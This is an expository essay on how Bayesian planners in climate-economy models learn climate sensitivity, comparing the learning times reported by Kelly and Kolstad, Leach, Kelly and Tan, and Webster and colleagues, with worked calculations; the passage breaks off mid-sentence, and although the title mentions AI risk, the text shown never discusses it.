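# Bayesian estimates of how long it takes to learn climate sensitivity, and what such models of AI risk would have to assume

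## Climate sensitivity and how a Bayesian model learns it

Climate sensitivity measures how strongly the planet warms when carbon dioxide builds up in the air. Its standard form, equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), is the global warming from a doubling of atmospheric CO2 once the oceans have adjusted. Its exact value is unknown, and the range that scientists consider likely has not narrowed much since the Charney Report of 1979, as Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier note in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025). This uncertainty makes it hard to choose an emissions policy, because much of the money spent on a strict policy will look wasted in hindsight if ECS is 2 °C, and a lax policy will look reckless if it is 5 °C.

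How soon scientists can estimate ECS precisely therefore affects what governments should do now. If it will take only ten years, a government can reasonably put off its most expensive measures until then. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, called this the "wait to learn" argument and thought it the most common one in the policy debate. *Learning and climate change*, an overview of research on the subject, describes the view as still influential. Its logic is disputed. Webster showed that the prospect of learning can justify either stricter or looser policy today, and some recent modelling points against delay. *Decarbonization Investment Strategies in an Uncertain Climate*, for example, finds that climate uncertainty favours earlier investment in emissions cuts. The argument also rests on the empirical premise that scientists will learn ECS soon, since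 a government that had to wait a hundred years would in effect be setting policy without the answer. Published estimates of the time needed range from about a decade to thousands of years.

Most of these answers come from integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a simple model of the climate to compare emissions policies. An imaginary planner sets the world's emissions each year. In the learning versions, she does not know the ECS and starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over its possible values. Each year she observes a new global temperature and uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, the probabilities that take the new observation into account. The posterior becomes the next year's prior. The learning is passive, meaning that she spends nothing on it and it happens as a by-product of events. As Hwang and colleagues point out, the existing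 models mostly assume one observation a year, always of the same precision.

### A climate in one equation

Greenhouse gases warm the planet by changing its energy balance. Scientists call this change radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. Aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, also exert a forcing, mostly a cooling one. Each doubling of CO2 adds roughly the same forcing, so modellers count CO2 in doublings, using a base-2 logarithm.

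Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, start from a simple heat budget. This year's temperature equals last year's, plus the forcing, minus the heat that a warmer planet radiates back to space, with the difference divided by the heat capacity of the upper ocean. A random weather shock comes on top. Collecting the terms gives

T(t) = b1·T(t−1) + b2·log2(M/M0) + noise

where T is warming above the preindustrial level, M is the concentration of greenhouse gases and M0 its preindustrial value. The coefficient b2 is the push that a doubling of CO2 gives to temperature each year. The coefficient b1 is the feedback parameter, the share of last year's warming that carries over into this year.

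The ECS follows in two steps. Hold CO2 at double its old level, so that the logarithm equals one, and ignore the weather. Once the climate has settled, this year's temperature equals last year's, so T = b1·T + b2, and therefore

ECS = b2/(1 − b1).

Climate sensitivity is also the sum of the warming that a doubling of CO2 adds each year. The doubling adds b2 in the first year, b1·b2 in the second, b1²·b2 in the third, and so on, and the whole series sums to b2/(1 − b1). With Kelly and Tan's values, b2 is about 0.97 °C and b1 is 0.65, so the doubling adds 0.97 °C in the first year, 0.63 °C in the second and 0.41 °C in the third, and the total approaches 2.76 °C.

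The model closes 35% of the remaining gap to that total every year, so nearly all of the eventual warming happens within a decade. The real climate responds much more slowly. Bauer and colleagues put its longest response timescales at more than two hundred years, because the deep ocean takes that long to warm. Climate scientists therefore also use the transient climate response (TCR), which is the warming when CO2 has doubled after rising 1% a year, before the oceans have fully warmed. Bauer and colleagues take 3 °C as their central value for ECS and only 1.6 °C for TCR. The same 1%-a-year experiment in the one-equation climate gives a TCR of about 2.7 °C, almost as high as its ECS. So in the model, temperature readings from the next few decades are directly informative about ECS, whereas in reality they would be informative mainly about TCR. This makes learning look easier than it is, which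 is a reason for caution about any of the shorter learning times.

### Why the upper tail is fat

Climate sensitivity is hard to estimate mostly because the formula for ECS has 1 − b1 in the denominator. Suppose the planner's prior for b1 is a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.13. At two standard deviations below the mean, one below, the mean itself, one above and two above, b1 is 0.39, 0.52, 0.65, 0.78 and 0.91, and ECS is 1.6, 2.0, 2.8, 4.4 and 10.7 °C. Equal steps in b1 produce ever larger steps in ECS. One more step would take b1 past 1, where warming feeds on itself and no equilibrium exists.

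*Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) gives the physical version of this argument. If nothing in the climate changed except surface temperature, a doubling of CO2 would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warming melts ice, adds water vapour to the air and alters clouds, and these changes cause further warming. If f is the fraction of the response that feeds back in this way, then ECS = 1.2/(1 − f). The separate feedbacks add up to f, and their uncertainties combine into the uncertainty in f. In Soden and Held's comparison of climate models, which the paper uses, water vapour and the related change of temperature with height contribute 0.31, clouds 0.22 and reflective ice and snow 0.09. Clouds account for most of the spread. An f of 0.41 gives an ECS of 2 °C and an f of 0.73 gives 4.5 °C, so fairly modest disagreement about the physics can produce the whole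 conventional range.

To get the full shape of the distribution one needs a change of variables. A small interval of ECS corresponds to an interval of b1 that is narrower by a factor of b2/ECS². The density of ECS is therefore

h(ECS) = (b2/ECS²) × (the normal density of b1, taken at 1 − b2/ECS).

As ECS becomes very large, 1 − b2/ECS approaches one and the normal density approaches a constant, so the probability density of ECS falls in proportion to 1/ECS². Doubling an already extreme ECS cuts its density to about a quarter, and the next doubling does the same, whereas an exponential decline would by then have brought the density almost to zero. A tail is fat if its density declines more slowly than exponentially, as this one does. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, use a narrower definition, decline according to a polynomial, which this distribution also meets. They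 conclude that the variance of ECS is infinite. The mean also diverges, by the same integral, so the 2.76 °C that Kelly and Tan call the mean of the prior is its median. In practice modellers cap ECS, and Kelly and Tan set the cap at 26.8 °C.

Any uncertainty about a total feedback that is well above zero produces a skewed distribution for ECS. The skew doesn't depend on chaos or on clouds being especially poorly understood. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, noted that papers from the 1980s had essentially the same result and that Roe and Baker's is probably the clearest statement of it. Roe and Baker also checked whether feedbacks that change strength as the planet warms could remove the skew. The two nonlinear effects they examined lower f by only 0.01 to 0.02, and the changes would have to be about 25 times as large to make the distribution symmetrical.

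Roe and Baker's further conclusion, that better knowledge of the feedbacks will do little to narrow the range of ECS, is more open to doubt. Hannart and colleagues (2009) replied that within the same framework a smaller spread in the feedbacks reduces the uncertainty in ECS almost proportionally. Roe and Armour (2011) then defended the skew itself, arguing that both observations and simulations produce it. The disagreement about narrowing arises mostly because the two sides measured different things. Roe and Baker looked at the probability that ECS lies between 4.5 and 8 °C, just beyond the conventional range. Their formula, with f centred on 0.65, puts that probability at about 18% when the standard deviation of f is 0.20, 20% when it is 0.13 and 18% when it is 0.10, so it barely changes. But if the standard deviation halves from 0.13 to 0.065, the central 95% range for ECS shrinks from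 2.0–12.6 °C to 2.5–5.4 °C, and the probability of an ECS between 4.5 and 8 °C also falls by half. Hannart and colleagues therefore seem to have been right about the width of the range.

Kelly and Tan took the mean and standard deviation of their prior for b1 from Roe and Baker's figures for f. The two formulas have the same form, but f does not involve time, while b1 is a yearly carry-over that depends on how much water the planet has to heat. With Kelly and Tan's own heat capacity, an f of 0.65 would correspond to a b1 of about 0.75. The calibration is good enough to show how such a model works, but not precise enough for its second decimal place to mean much.

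### How a year of data changes the planner's mind

Suppose now that b1 is the only thing the planner does not know. She knows the CO2 concentration and she knows b2, so she can subtract b2·log2(M/M0) from this year's temperature. What is left is b1 times last year's warming, plus the weather. If she divides that by last year's warming she has an estimate of b1, with an error equal to the weather shock divided by the warming. Bayes' rule then averages the estimate with her prior, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If S is the variance of her beliefs about b1 before the observation, S' the variance afterwards, T last year's warming and σ the standard deviation of the weather noise, the rule is

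S' = S/(1 + S·T²/σ²).

The formula is easier to read when inverted, as 1/S' = 1/S + T²/σ². The inverse of a variance is called the precision, and each year adds T²/σ² to the precision of the planner's estimate.

Warming speeds learning because b1 multiplies last year's warming, so the predictions of two candidate values move further apart as warming increases. If last year was 1 °C warmer than preindustrial times, values of 0.65 and 0.70 predict temperatures only 0.05 °C apart this year. If last year was 2 °C warmer, the predictions differ by 0.10 °C. The weather moves the global average by about 0.11 °C from year to year in Kelly and Tan's calibration, so in the cooler world a single year of data does little to show which value is right. The information from each year is proportional to the square of the ratio of warming to noise, so doubling the warming quadruples it and doubling the noise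 cuts it to a quarter. Emissions cuts therefore slow learning by holding temperature down.

A drawback of the rule is that the observed temperature enters the variance formula only through T. The planner therefore grows more certain every year on schedule, even if the readings keep surprising her. But Bauer and colleagues mention work suggesting that uncertainty about climate sensitivity may widen before it narrows.

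### A worked example

The estimate below illustrates roughly how long it takes to learn ECS to within 5%. It uses Kelly and Tan's calibration (b1 = 0.65, prior standard deviation 0.13, noise 0.11 °C, ECS 2.76 °C) but is not one of their results. It assumes a constant level of warming, a known b2, and a planner whose best guess equals the true value throughout.

An error of 5% in ECS corresponds to an error of about 5% in 1 − b1, which is 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175. For a one-sided test at 95% confidence, that error must equal 1.645 standard deviations, so the planner needs a standard deviation of 0.0106 on b1, or a precision of about 8,840. Her prior has a precision of 59, and each year at 1 °C of warming adds 1/0.11², or about 83. She therefore needs (8,840 − 59)/83, or roughly 106 years. At 2 °C, each year adds four times as much precision, so she needs roughly 27 years.

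The 5% conversion is an approximation. Because the ECS formula is curved, values that are too high take longer to rule out than values that are too low. An exact calculation gives 96 years at 1 °C to rule out values 5% too low and 117 years to rule out values 5% too high. At 2 °C, it gives 24 and 29 years.

The prior contributes very little here, less than a single year of data at 1 °C. Leaving it out, the calculation collapses into one expression:

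years ≈ (1.645 × σ × ECS / (0.05 × b2 × T))²

At a given temperature, the time needed to learn ECS grows with the square of its true value. With 1 °C of warming, an ECS of 2 °C takes about 55 years to establish and an ECS of 5 °C takes about 350. This is because ECS has 1 − b1 in its denominator, so when b1 is near one, a tiny error in b1 produces a large error in ECS, and the planner has to estimate b1 much more precisely. But a more sensitive planet also warms more for the same amount of CO2, and warming speeds learning. This helps to explain why the learning time in Kelly and Tan's simulations less than doubles as the true ECS goes from 2 to 5 °C, even though the planner there cuts emissions much more when ECS is high.

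Several of the model's assumptions make learning look faster than it would be. The model treats weather shocks as independent from year to year, but real climate variability persists, so ten real years provide less new information than ten model years. It also treats the effect of CO2 on forcing as known exactly. According to Bauer and colleagues, every earlier study of learning rates made that assumption, although the true value is uncertain and hard to separate from the strength of the feedbacks. The model also omits aerosols, which mask an unknown amount of the warming. Assuming a constant 1 °C, however, makes learning look slower than it would be in a world that is still warming.

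### What counts as having learned

The "within 5%" threshold was a choice, and a learning time is undefined without one. A Bayesian with noisy data never finishes learning, because the variance shrinks every year but never reaches zero.

Two criteria for learning recur in this literature. Full learning occurs when the planner can reject, with 95% confidence, values more than 5% above or below the true one. Only the modeller can tell when this happens, because the planner does not know the true value. Partial learning occurs when the planner can reject very high values, though the exact value is still uncertain. Kelly and Tan set the threshold at 1.5 °C above the current best estimate and require 99% or 99.9% confidence. With a best estimate of 2.76 °C, the planner must rule out an ECS of 4.26 °C or more, which has a probability of about one in six under the prior. Bauer and colleagues measure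 learning differently, by comparing the width of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles with its initial width.

The choice matters enormously. Here is the same illustrative planner, with the same prior and the same thermometer, held to each standard in turn.

| Criterion | Years at 1 °C of warming | Years at 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the 5th–95th percentile range for ECS | about 1 | less than 1 |
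| Reject ECS of 4.26 °C or more, 99% confidence | about 4 | about 1 |
| Reject ECS of 4.26 °C or more, 99.9% confidence | about 7 | about 2 |
| Reject values 5% too high or too low, 95% confidence | 106 to 117 | 27 to 29 |

The learning times in the middle rows differ from those in the last row because the targets differ in width. Between an ECS of 2.76 and one of 4.26 °C, b1 differs by 0.12, about seven times the 0.0175 that separates the true value from values 5% away. The years needed fall with the square of that distance, and the stricter confidence level for the high values offsets only part of this advantage. A policy-maker concerned mainly with the worst cases could therefore have an answer earlier than a scientist who wants the value itself.

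The top row is also a reason to doubt the model. It implies that one year at 1 °C of warming would halve the range for climate sensitivity, but the published range has hardly narrowed in more than four decades of research and measurement since the Charney Report. Bauer and colleagues attribute the slow progress to the short history of a clear warming signal and the uncertain cooling from aerosols. Conte and Kelly add that feedbacks and the deep ocean's uptake of heat play out over centuries, far longer than the modern temperature record. The one-equation model leaves out all of these problems. Its planner has one unknown, one source of noise and an ocean that adjusts within a decade, yet she still needs about a lifetime of data to meet the strict criterion.

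## Kelly and Kolstad, and Leach: one unknown parameter and then two

Many later estimates of learning time build on the model in Kelly and Kolstad's *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution* (1999). In that model of economic growth, a Bayesian planner needs about 90 years of temperature data to learn how the climate responds to carbon. Leach's *The Climate Change Learning Curve* (2004) makes two climate parameters unknown instead of one, which raises the learning time to thousands of years. Much of the confusion about learning times comes from the gap between these two results.

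### The planner in a growing economy

In a growth model of this kind, the world economy produces output from capital and labour, and production emits greenhouse gases. The gases accumulate and warm the planet, and the warming destroys part of future output. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, investment and emissions cuts. She aims to maximise total welfare over time, giving less weight to later years.

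Kelly and Kolstad add a random shock to each year's temperature, so a hot year might mean that the planet responds strongly to carbon, or only that the weather was unusual. Without the shock, the planner could work out a single unknown parameter from one year's reading.

Modellers solve such a problem by working with the value of the planner's position, which includes her beliefs:

value of this year's position = the highest attainable sum of (this year's welfare + discounted expected value of next year's position)

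With one unknown, her position consists of the capital stock, the CO2 concentration, the temperature, and the mean and variance of her beliefs about the unknown. Because her beliefs are part of her position, she takes into account that she will know more next year and can change course.

An older and simpler method leaves this out. The modeller runs an ordinary model many times, each time with a different climate sensitivity, and averages the resulting policies. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, point out that the planner in each run knows the sensitivity perfectly, and only the modeller is uncertain. The method therefore assumes that the uncertainty is resolved before anyone sets policy, which makes it a poor way to test whether waiting for information makes sense.

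### What the planner does not know

Accounts of the paper differ on which parameter is unknown, even though David Kelly is an author of all of them. Kelly and Tan call it the heat capacity of the ocean and report that learning was complete after about 90 years. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021), in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, describe the paper in their main text as a study of learning about climate sensitivity and say learning took up to 100 years. In a footnote, they write that the unknown was the forcing parameter, which sets how much extra energy a given rise in CO2 traps, not the strength of the feedbacks.

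In the one-equation climate, the coefficient b2, the yearly push from a doubling of CO2, equals the forcing from a doubling divided by the heat capacity. The ECS does not depend on the heat capacity, because a larger ocean takes longer to warm but ends up at the same temperature. A planner uncertain only about the heat capacity would therefore know the ECS from the start, but not how quickly the planet warms. If she were uncertain about the forcing instead, she would also be uncertain about the ECS, which is proportional to it.

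The footnote therefore seems the better guide, since it explains how the paper can be about climate sensitivity. The two descriptions are also closer than they look. If the modeller fixes b1 and makes b2 uncertain, the uncertainty about b2 could come from either the forcing or the heat capacity.

The shape of the planner's beliefs about ECS depends on which parameter is unknown. If b1 is known, a 10% error in b2 produces a 10% error in ECS, so a bell curve for b2 gives a bell curve for ECS. The fat upper tail comes from uncertainty about b1, so the planner's beliefs have no such tail when only the forcing is uncertain.

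It hardly affects the time needed to learn the exact value. Write x for the number of doublings of CO2, so that x = log2(M/M0). If b2 is the only unknown, each year adds x²/σ² to the precision of the planner's estimate, and the time she needs to learn it to within 5% is

years ≈ (1.645 × σ / (0.05 × b2 × x))²

Once the climate has settled, warming equals ECS times x. Substituting this gives the same expression as when b1 was the only unknown. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, the planner needs about 107 years at 1 °C of warming and 27 years at 2 °C, whichever coefficient she is uncertain about.

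Kelly and Tan, with a different unknown, estimated that full learning takes about 80 years and called this roughly consistent with the earlier work. This is not surprising, because they took their learning model and random temperature process from Kelly and Kolstad and from Leach, and used Leach's figure for the variance of the weather shock. Models with the same equation and similar noise should give similar answers, so their agreement is not evidence that the equation describes the real climate.

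### Cutting emissions slows learning

Kelly and Kolstad's planner influences how fast she learns. When b2 is unknown, the signal grows with x, so cutting emissions slows learning, as it does when b1 is unknown. In the illustrative calculation, a planner who holds CO2 at 1.5 times its preindustrial level needs about 41 years to learn b2 to within 5%, while one who lets CO2 double and holds it there needs about 14.

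The same reasoning applies to anything that keeps the planet cool, and Kelly and colleagues find that moderate solar geoengineering, which reflects sunlight into space, also slows learning.

This trade-off depends on how the noise enters the model. Kelly and Kolstad add the shock to temperature, so the noise stays the same size while the signal grows. In Karp and Zhang's *Regulation with anticipated learning about environmental damages* (2006), a regulator learns how harmful a stock of pollution is, and the random shock multiplies the damage. More pollution increases the signal and the noise proportionally, so the regulator learns at the same rate whatever he emits. Karp and Zhang add in a footnote that an additive shock would restore his influence over learning. An additive shock seems more natural for global temperature, because yearly weather does not obviously become more variable in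 proportion to warming.

Hwang (2014), in *Fat-tailed Uncertainty and the Learning-effect*, argues that this trade-off makes the best climate policy somewhat less strict when learning is possible. In his analysis, an emissions cut lowers future forcing, which makes very high temperatures less likely. But it also leaves the planner with less information, so her range of possible temperatures stays wider than it would be without the cut. This loss of information offsets some of the gain from lower forcing, and the offset grows with the amount of information that emissions generate.

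His argument is theoretical and does not show that the effect is large. Karp and Zhang (2001), in *Bayesian Learning and the Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, compared an active learner, who considers how his choices affect later information, with a passive one, who takes that information as given. They class Kelly and Kolstad's planner as active, although she spends nothing on research. In their own simulations, which concern learning about damages, the best level of emissions was almost the same with active learning, passive learning and no learning. They also thought it unlikely that any regulator would manipulate the world's carbon stock to study it, though they said this might make sense for a pollutant that decays quickly.

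In Karp and Zhang's 2006 paper, the prospect of learning reduces early abatement significantly. Emissions cannot affect learning in that model, so the regulator cannot be abating less in order to learn faster. Karp and Zhang attribute the reduction to flexibility, since a regulator who can tighten policy after bad news has less reason to fear it. This gives little reason to think that the world should emit more for the sake of better data. The trade-off between abatement and learning matters mainly as a reason to expect slower learning under strict policies.

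### Leach's second unknown

Leach started from a dispute over climate change. People who worry about it hold that carbon emissions have raised temperatures. People who do not worry hold that the world is passing through a long warm spell, caused by random shocks that take time to fade. To represent both positions, a planner has to be uncertain about two coefficients at once. The first, b1, which Leach calls the coefficient of autoregression, sets how long any temperature disturbance persists. The second, b2, is the effect of carbon. If b1 is high, a few chance hot years can keep temperatures up for a long time, so carbon need not explain much of the warming. Lasting warmth is evidence about carbon when b1 is low, because chance warmth then fades quickly.

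Leach found that when both coefficients are unknown, learning may take on the order of thousands of years. He presented this as a correction to earlier predictions that the uncertainty would resolve quickly. Karp and Zhang describe his model as a generalisation of Kelly and Kolstad's. The later journal version is Leach (2007), *The climate change learning curve*.

The second unknown also makes the model harder to solve. A mean and a variance describe the planner's beliefs about one unknown, but describing her beliefs about two takes five numbers: two means, two variances and the covariance between the coefficients. To handle this, Leach used a new solution method based on random sampling and least squares.

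### Why the second unknown costs so much

A numerical example shows the difficulty. Suppose the climate has settled at 1 °C of warming, which in the illustrative calibration means that CO2 stands at 0.36 doublings. The planner compares three descriptions of the climate:

| b1 | b2 (°C per year) | Warming predicted for next year | Share of a chance warm year left after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
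| 0.55 | 1.25 | 1.0 °C | 55% |
| 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.0 °C | 65% |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 1.0 °C | 75% |

All three descriptions predict the same temperature, so a thousand readings of exactly 1 °C would not help her choose between them. She can tell them apart only by how quickly chance departures from that temperature fade. If one year is 0.1 °C too warm, they predict that 0.055, 0.065 or 0.075 °C of the excess will remain a year later. Adjacent predictions differ by only 0.01 °C, while the next year's weather adds a new shock of about 0.11 °C.

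Kelly and colleagues give the updating rule for a planner with two unknowns. In their paper the second unknown is how well geoengineering works, but the rule has the same form here. If T is last year's warming, each year of data adds

- T²/σ² to the precision on b1,
- x²/σ² to the precision on b2, and
- T·x/σ² to a cross term that links the two.

The cross term does the damage. It grows when temperature and forcing are high together, and it measures how easily an error in one coefficient can hide behind an opposite error in the other. Solving for the variance of a single coefficient, and leaving the prior aside, gives

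variance with both unknown = variance with one unknown × 1/(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between last year's temperature and the forcing. (Here it has to be measured from their preindustrial levels, because the equation has no constant term.) The multiplier is about 10 at a correlation of 0.95 and about 50 at 0.99. Since variance falls roughly in proportion to the number of years, the learning time increases by the same factor.

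Forcing drives temperature, so correlations this high are normal. In the settled climate at 1 °C, CO2 is constant and weather moves the temperature by only about 0.14 °C around its usual level, including the persistence of each shock. The correlation is then 0.99 and the multiplier is 49, so the 107 years needed to learn b2 on its own become about 5,200. This illustration is not Leach's own calculation, but it gives the same order of magnitude that he reported.

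Extra warming no longer speeds up learning either, because both coefficients explain the stronger signal equally well. At 2 °C the planner would need only 27 years if b2 were the only unknown, but the correlation rises to 0.997, which makes the multiplier about 190 and the learning time again about 5,100 years. Less variable weather also does little to help, because the planner learns about b1 only from how chance fluctuations fade, and smaller fluctuations provide less evidence. In this special case the trade-off between abatement and learning almost disappears.

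A planner could estimate both coefficients more easily if forcing and temperature moved separately. Suppose CO2 could suddenly return to its preindustrial level. After five years, about 5% of the warming would remain if b1 were 0.55, and about 24% if it were 0.75. If the planet had warmed by 1 °C, that difference would be easy to detect despite variation in the weather. Real CO2 concentrations change far too slowly for this. Steadily rising emissions keep forcing and temperature moving together, which is the worst case for estimating both coefficients.

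### Learning the ratio without learning its parts

A planner who cares about ECS may not need both coefficients. In the example above, all three pairs of b1 and b2 give an ECS of about 2.8 °C. In a settled climate, the ratio of the average readings, T/x, equals b2/(1 − b1), which is the ECS, so the pairs she cannot tell apart are those that imply the same ECS. If she overestimates b1, she will underestimate b2, and the two errors cancel in the ratio.

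The next table extends the illustrative calculation to both cases. The calculation assumes a settled climate, a planner whose best guesses are correct, the earlier prior for b1, and no prior information about b2.

| What she learns to within 5%, with 95% confidence | What is unknown | Years at 1 °C | Years at 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECS | b2 | 107 | 27 |
| ECS | b1 and b2 | about 117 | about 33 |
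| b1 | b1 and b2 | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |
| b2 | b1 and b2 | about 5,200 | about 5,100 |

The second unknown adds about a decade to the time needed to learn ECS and thousands of years to the time needed to learn b2.

The errors cancel only partly while the planet is still warming, because temperature then lags behind its settled value and the indistinguishable pairs no longer have exactly the same ECS. If CO2 rises 1% a year from its preindustrial level, the same calculation gives about 60 years to learn ECS with b2 unknown and roughly 70 with both unknown. The difference is small because the one-equation climate adjusts within a decade. In the real climate the errors would cancel much less completely, because the ocean takes centuries to adjust. Measured temperatures therefore stay well below their eventual level, and very different values of ECS can fit the same record.

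The separate coefficients are still worth knowing, because b1 determines how quickly temperature would respond to a change of course. The planner has difficulty separating them because her only evidence is one series of global temperatures. If physicists could tell her b2 to within a few per cent, the century of data that gives her the ECS would also give her b1, since b1 = 1 − b2/ECS. The multiplier of 50 applies to someone who learns about the climate only from global temperatures. Climate scientists also use other evidence, but the models leave it out once the planner has formed her prior. Modellers who treat a coefficient as known are assuming that this other evidence has already established its value. Bauer and colleagues later dropped that assumption and made all of their climate parameters uncertain.

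### Why Leach is cited for both answers

Later authors describe Leach's results in ways that are hard to reconcile. Kelly and Tan say he found learning about climate sensitivity to be extremely slow, yet they also call their own estimate of 80 years roughly consistent with his results. Kelly and colleagues mention only one unknown in his work, the parameter that governs the persistence of temperature. In his own summary of the 2004 paper, Leach reports that learning takes thousands of years with two unknowns.

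Part of the explanation is probably that these authors mean different versions of Leach's model. It generalises Kelly and Kolstad's, so it includes the case in which the planner knows one coefficient and is unsure of the other. Learning should take about a century in that case, as it does in the other models with one unknown. The estimate of thousands of years is for the version with two unknowns. Kelly and Tan would naturally compare their 80 years with the one-unknown case, but they give no separate figure for Leach, so this is an inference.

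How long learning takes also depends on what the planner has to learn. Leach's summary refers to uncertainty about two parameters in the temperature equation, while Kelly and Tan's test concerns ECS, which is a ratio of terms in that equation. As the table shows, the same planner, with the same data, can need about a century to learn the ratio and several thousand years to learn the parameters, so both numbers can be right even for the same model.

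Thousands of years is a reasonable estimate of how long a planner using only global temperature would need to separate persistence from the effect of carbon. This kind of model doesn't justify citing that figure as the time until scientists know climate sensitivity. For ECS itself, the one-equation models suggest roughly a century, which is probably too optimistic because they omit the ocean's slow response.

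### Best guesses and uncertainty in Leach's policy result

Leach also put his learning model into a growth model to see what policy the planner should choose. The choice depended on the mean of the planner's prior for carbon's effect, but not on its variance. Two planners with the same best guess would therefore choose the same policy, even if one were much less sure of it.

This is compatible with Kelly and Kolstad's simulations, which, as Karp and Zhang summarise them, showed that abatement is sensitive to the state of knowledge. The two results agree if most of that sensitivity comes from the planner's best guess.

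One explanation for Leach's result is that learning that takes thousands of years is practically the same as not learning. Karp and Zhang's 2006 paper shows that if damages are proportional to the unknown parameter and the regulator will never learn more about it, he can use his best guess in place of the true value and ignore the uncertainty. Uncertainty matters when he expects to learn, or when damages rise faster than in proportion to the unknown, so that a bad surprise adds more damage than an equally large good one removes. Leach's planner expects to learn very little within any period that affects her decisions, and Leach's result suggests that the second condition also had little effect in his model.

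The finding may not carry over to models in which extreme outcomes matter more. When b1 is uncertain, the variance of the planner's beliefs determines how much probability lies in the fat upper tail of ECS. Whether she responds to that tail depends on how steeply damages rise with temperature and where the modeller caps the possible values. Kelly and Tan, who use a fat-tailed prior and describe their damage parameters as relatively conservative, still find that uncertainty alone lowers emissions substantially.

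If Leach is right, the case for waiting is much weaker. The planner in his model gains almost nothing from a delay, because she still couldn't separate the two coefficients after two more centuries of data. Her uncertainty also gives her no reason to do more or less in the meantime. She should act now on her best estimate and revise the policy as that estimate changes.

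## Webster and colleagues: uncertain ocean heat uptake and the case for waiting

A planner who cannot learn much for a century seems to have no reason to wait. Whether that is true depends on how quickly the planner can learn ECS from observations when the ocean warms slowly, and on how much the speed of learning matters for policy today. Webster, Jakobovits and Norton studied both questions in *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy* (2008). They used a stochastic version of DICE-99, an integrated assessment model by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. In this version, the planner is uncertain and learns over time.

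### Balancing costs or keeping to a limit

In the first half of the study, the modellers set the rate of learning themselves and compared the resulting near-term policies. They found that the effect of learning depends strongly on whether the planner balances the cost of emissions cuts against the damage they avoid or tries to keep warming below a fixed limit as cheaply as possible.

A small example, which is not theirs, shows why this matters. Suppose there are two periods, and emissions will be 10 units in each if nobody cuts them. Cutting n units in a period costs n²/2, so the last unit cut costs about n. Each unit emitted does damage worth 2 if ECS is low and 8 if it is high, and the two are equally likely. The expected damage is therefore 5 per unit, and a planner who balances costs against damage cuts 5 units in the first period. If she learns the ECS before the second period, she will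 then cut either 2 or 8 units. Otherwise she will cut 5 again. Her first-period cut is 5 in both cases, because nothing she does later changes the harm from a unit emitted now.

With a temperature limit instead, she must cut 2 units in total if ECS is low and 12 if it is high. If she will not learn which, she has to prepare for the high value, and it is cheapest to cut 6 units in each period. If she will learn, it is better to cut 4 now, then 8 more if ECS is high or none if it is low. The prospect of learning lowers her first cut by a third, because each unit she emits now may force her to cut another later, when the last units are expensive.

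Learning can also tighten policy. If she only needs an even chance of staying below the limit, then without learning she can plan for the low ECS and cut 1 unit now. If she expects to learn the ECS and intends to keep to the limit whatever she finds, she must cut 4 units now. Whether learning loosens or tightens policy under a temperature limit therefore depends on the exact wording of the limit.

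The damage per unit is constant in this example, which is close to how the older models treat it. Webster noted in 2000 that Nordhaus's widely used damage function is very nearly linear over the CO2 concentrations that reasonable near-term policies would produce.

### Uncertain ocean heat uptake

In the second half of the study, Webster and colleagues calculated how quickly a planner would learn the ECS. They chose a true value, simulated the temperatures that would follow from it, and used Bayes' rule to update the planner's beliefs. Learning took longer when the planner was also uncertain how fast the ocean takes up heat, unless the planner had additional observations, such as sea-level rise.

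The reason is that the surface warms less while the deep ocean is absorbing heat. A standard approximation is

T = F/(r + u)

where T is the surface warming and F the radiative forcing. For each degree of surface warming, the planet radiates r more watts per square metre to space and passes u into the ocean. Once the ocean has caught up, u no longer matters, so ECS is the forcing from a doubling of CO2, about 4 watts per square metre, divided by r. Here are three planets with half that forcing, as an illustration:

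| ECS (°C) | r | u | Surface warming so far (°C) | Heat entering the ocean (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

A planner who knows u can work out the ECS from the surface temperature, but without u she cannot tell these planets apart, however precise her thermometer. In Leach's model, errors in the two unknowns cancelled out in the ECS once the climate had settled, but here one planet's ECS is twice another's. Longer records help somewhat because the ocean's heat uptake changes as it warms, but the deep ocean changes slowly.

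Sea level helps because water expands as it warms. The ocean on the planet with an ECS of 5 °C absorbs three times as much heat as the ocean on the planet with 2.5 °C, so thermal expansion should raise its sea level roughly three times as fast. But melting ice also raises sea level, and Kelly and Tan point out that learning about sea-level rise would be slower if ice sheets varied much for reasons unrelated to temperature. Sea-level data are probably only a partial remedy anyway, since Bauer and colleagues gave their simulated observer data on ocean heat content and still found that uncertainty about the deep ocean limits learning when ECS is high.

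A planner who ignores this uncertainty can become more confident in a wrong estimate. If she is on the planet with an ECS of 5 °C but wrongly treats u as known to be 0.4, each year of data will make her more confident that the ECS is 2.5 °C. In *Negative learning and global environmental change*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) use the term negative learning for when new information leads scientists' beliefs away from the right answer over time. They think it may have affected policy on the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet, among other things, and their simulations show that it can cause bad decisions and large losses of welfare. Waiting for better information is especially vulnerable to negative learning because it relies on later estimates being closer to the truth.

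### When future learning changes today's choice

Webster's 2000 report, published as a journal article in 2002, sets out when the prospect of learning should affect policy. He compared two extreme cases in which a planner chooses emissions now and again in ten years. In one, she learns the exact severity of climate damage before the second choice, and in the other she learns nothing. The difference between her first choices in the two cases is the largest effect that learning could have.

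His main result concerns marginal costs, the costs of one more unit. Write x1 and x2 for emissions in the two periods and C2 for the costs of the second period, including damage. Then

if ∂²C2/∂x1∂x2 = 0, the best x1 is the same with and without learning.

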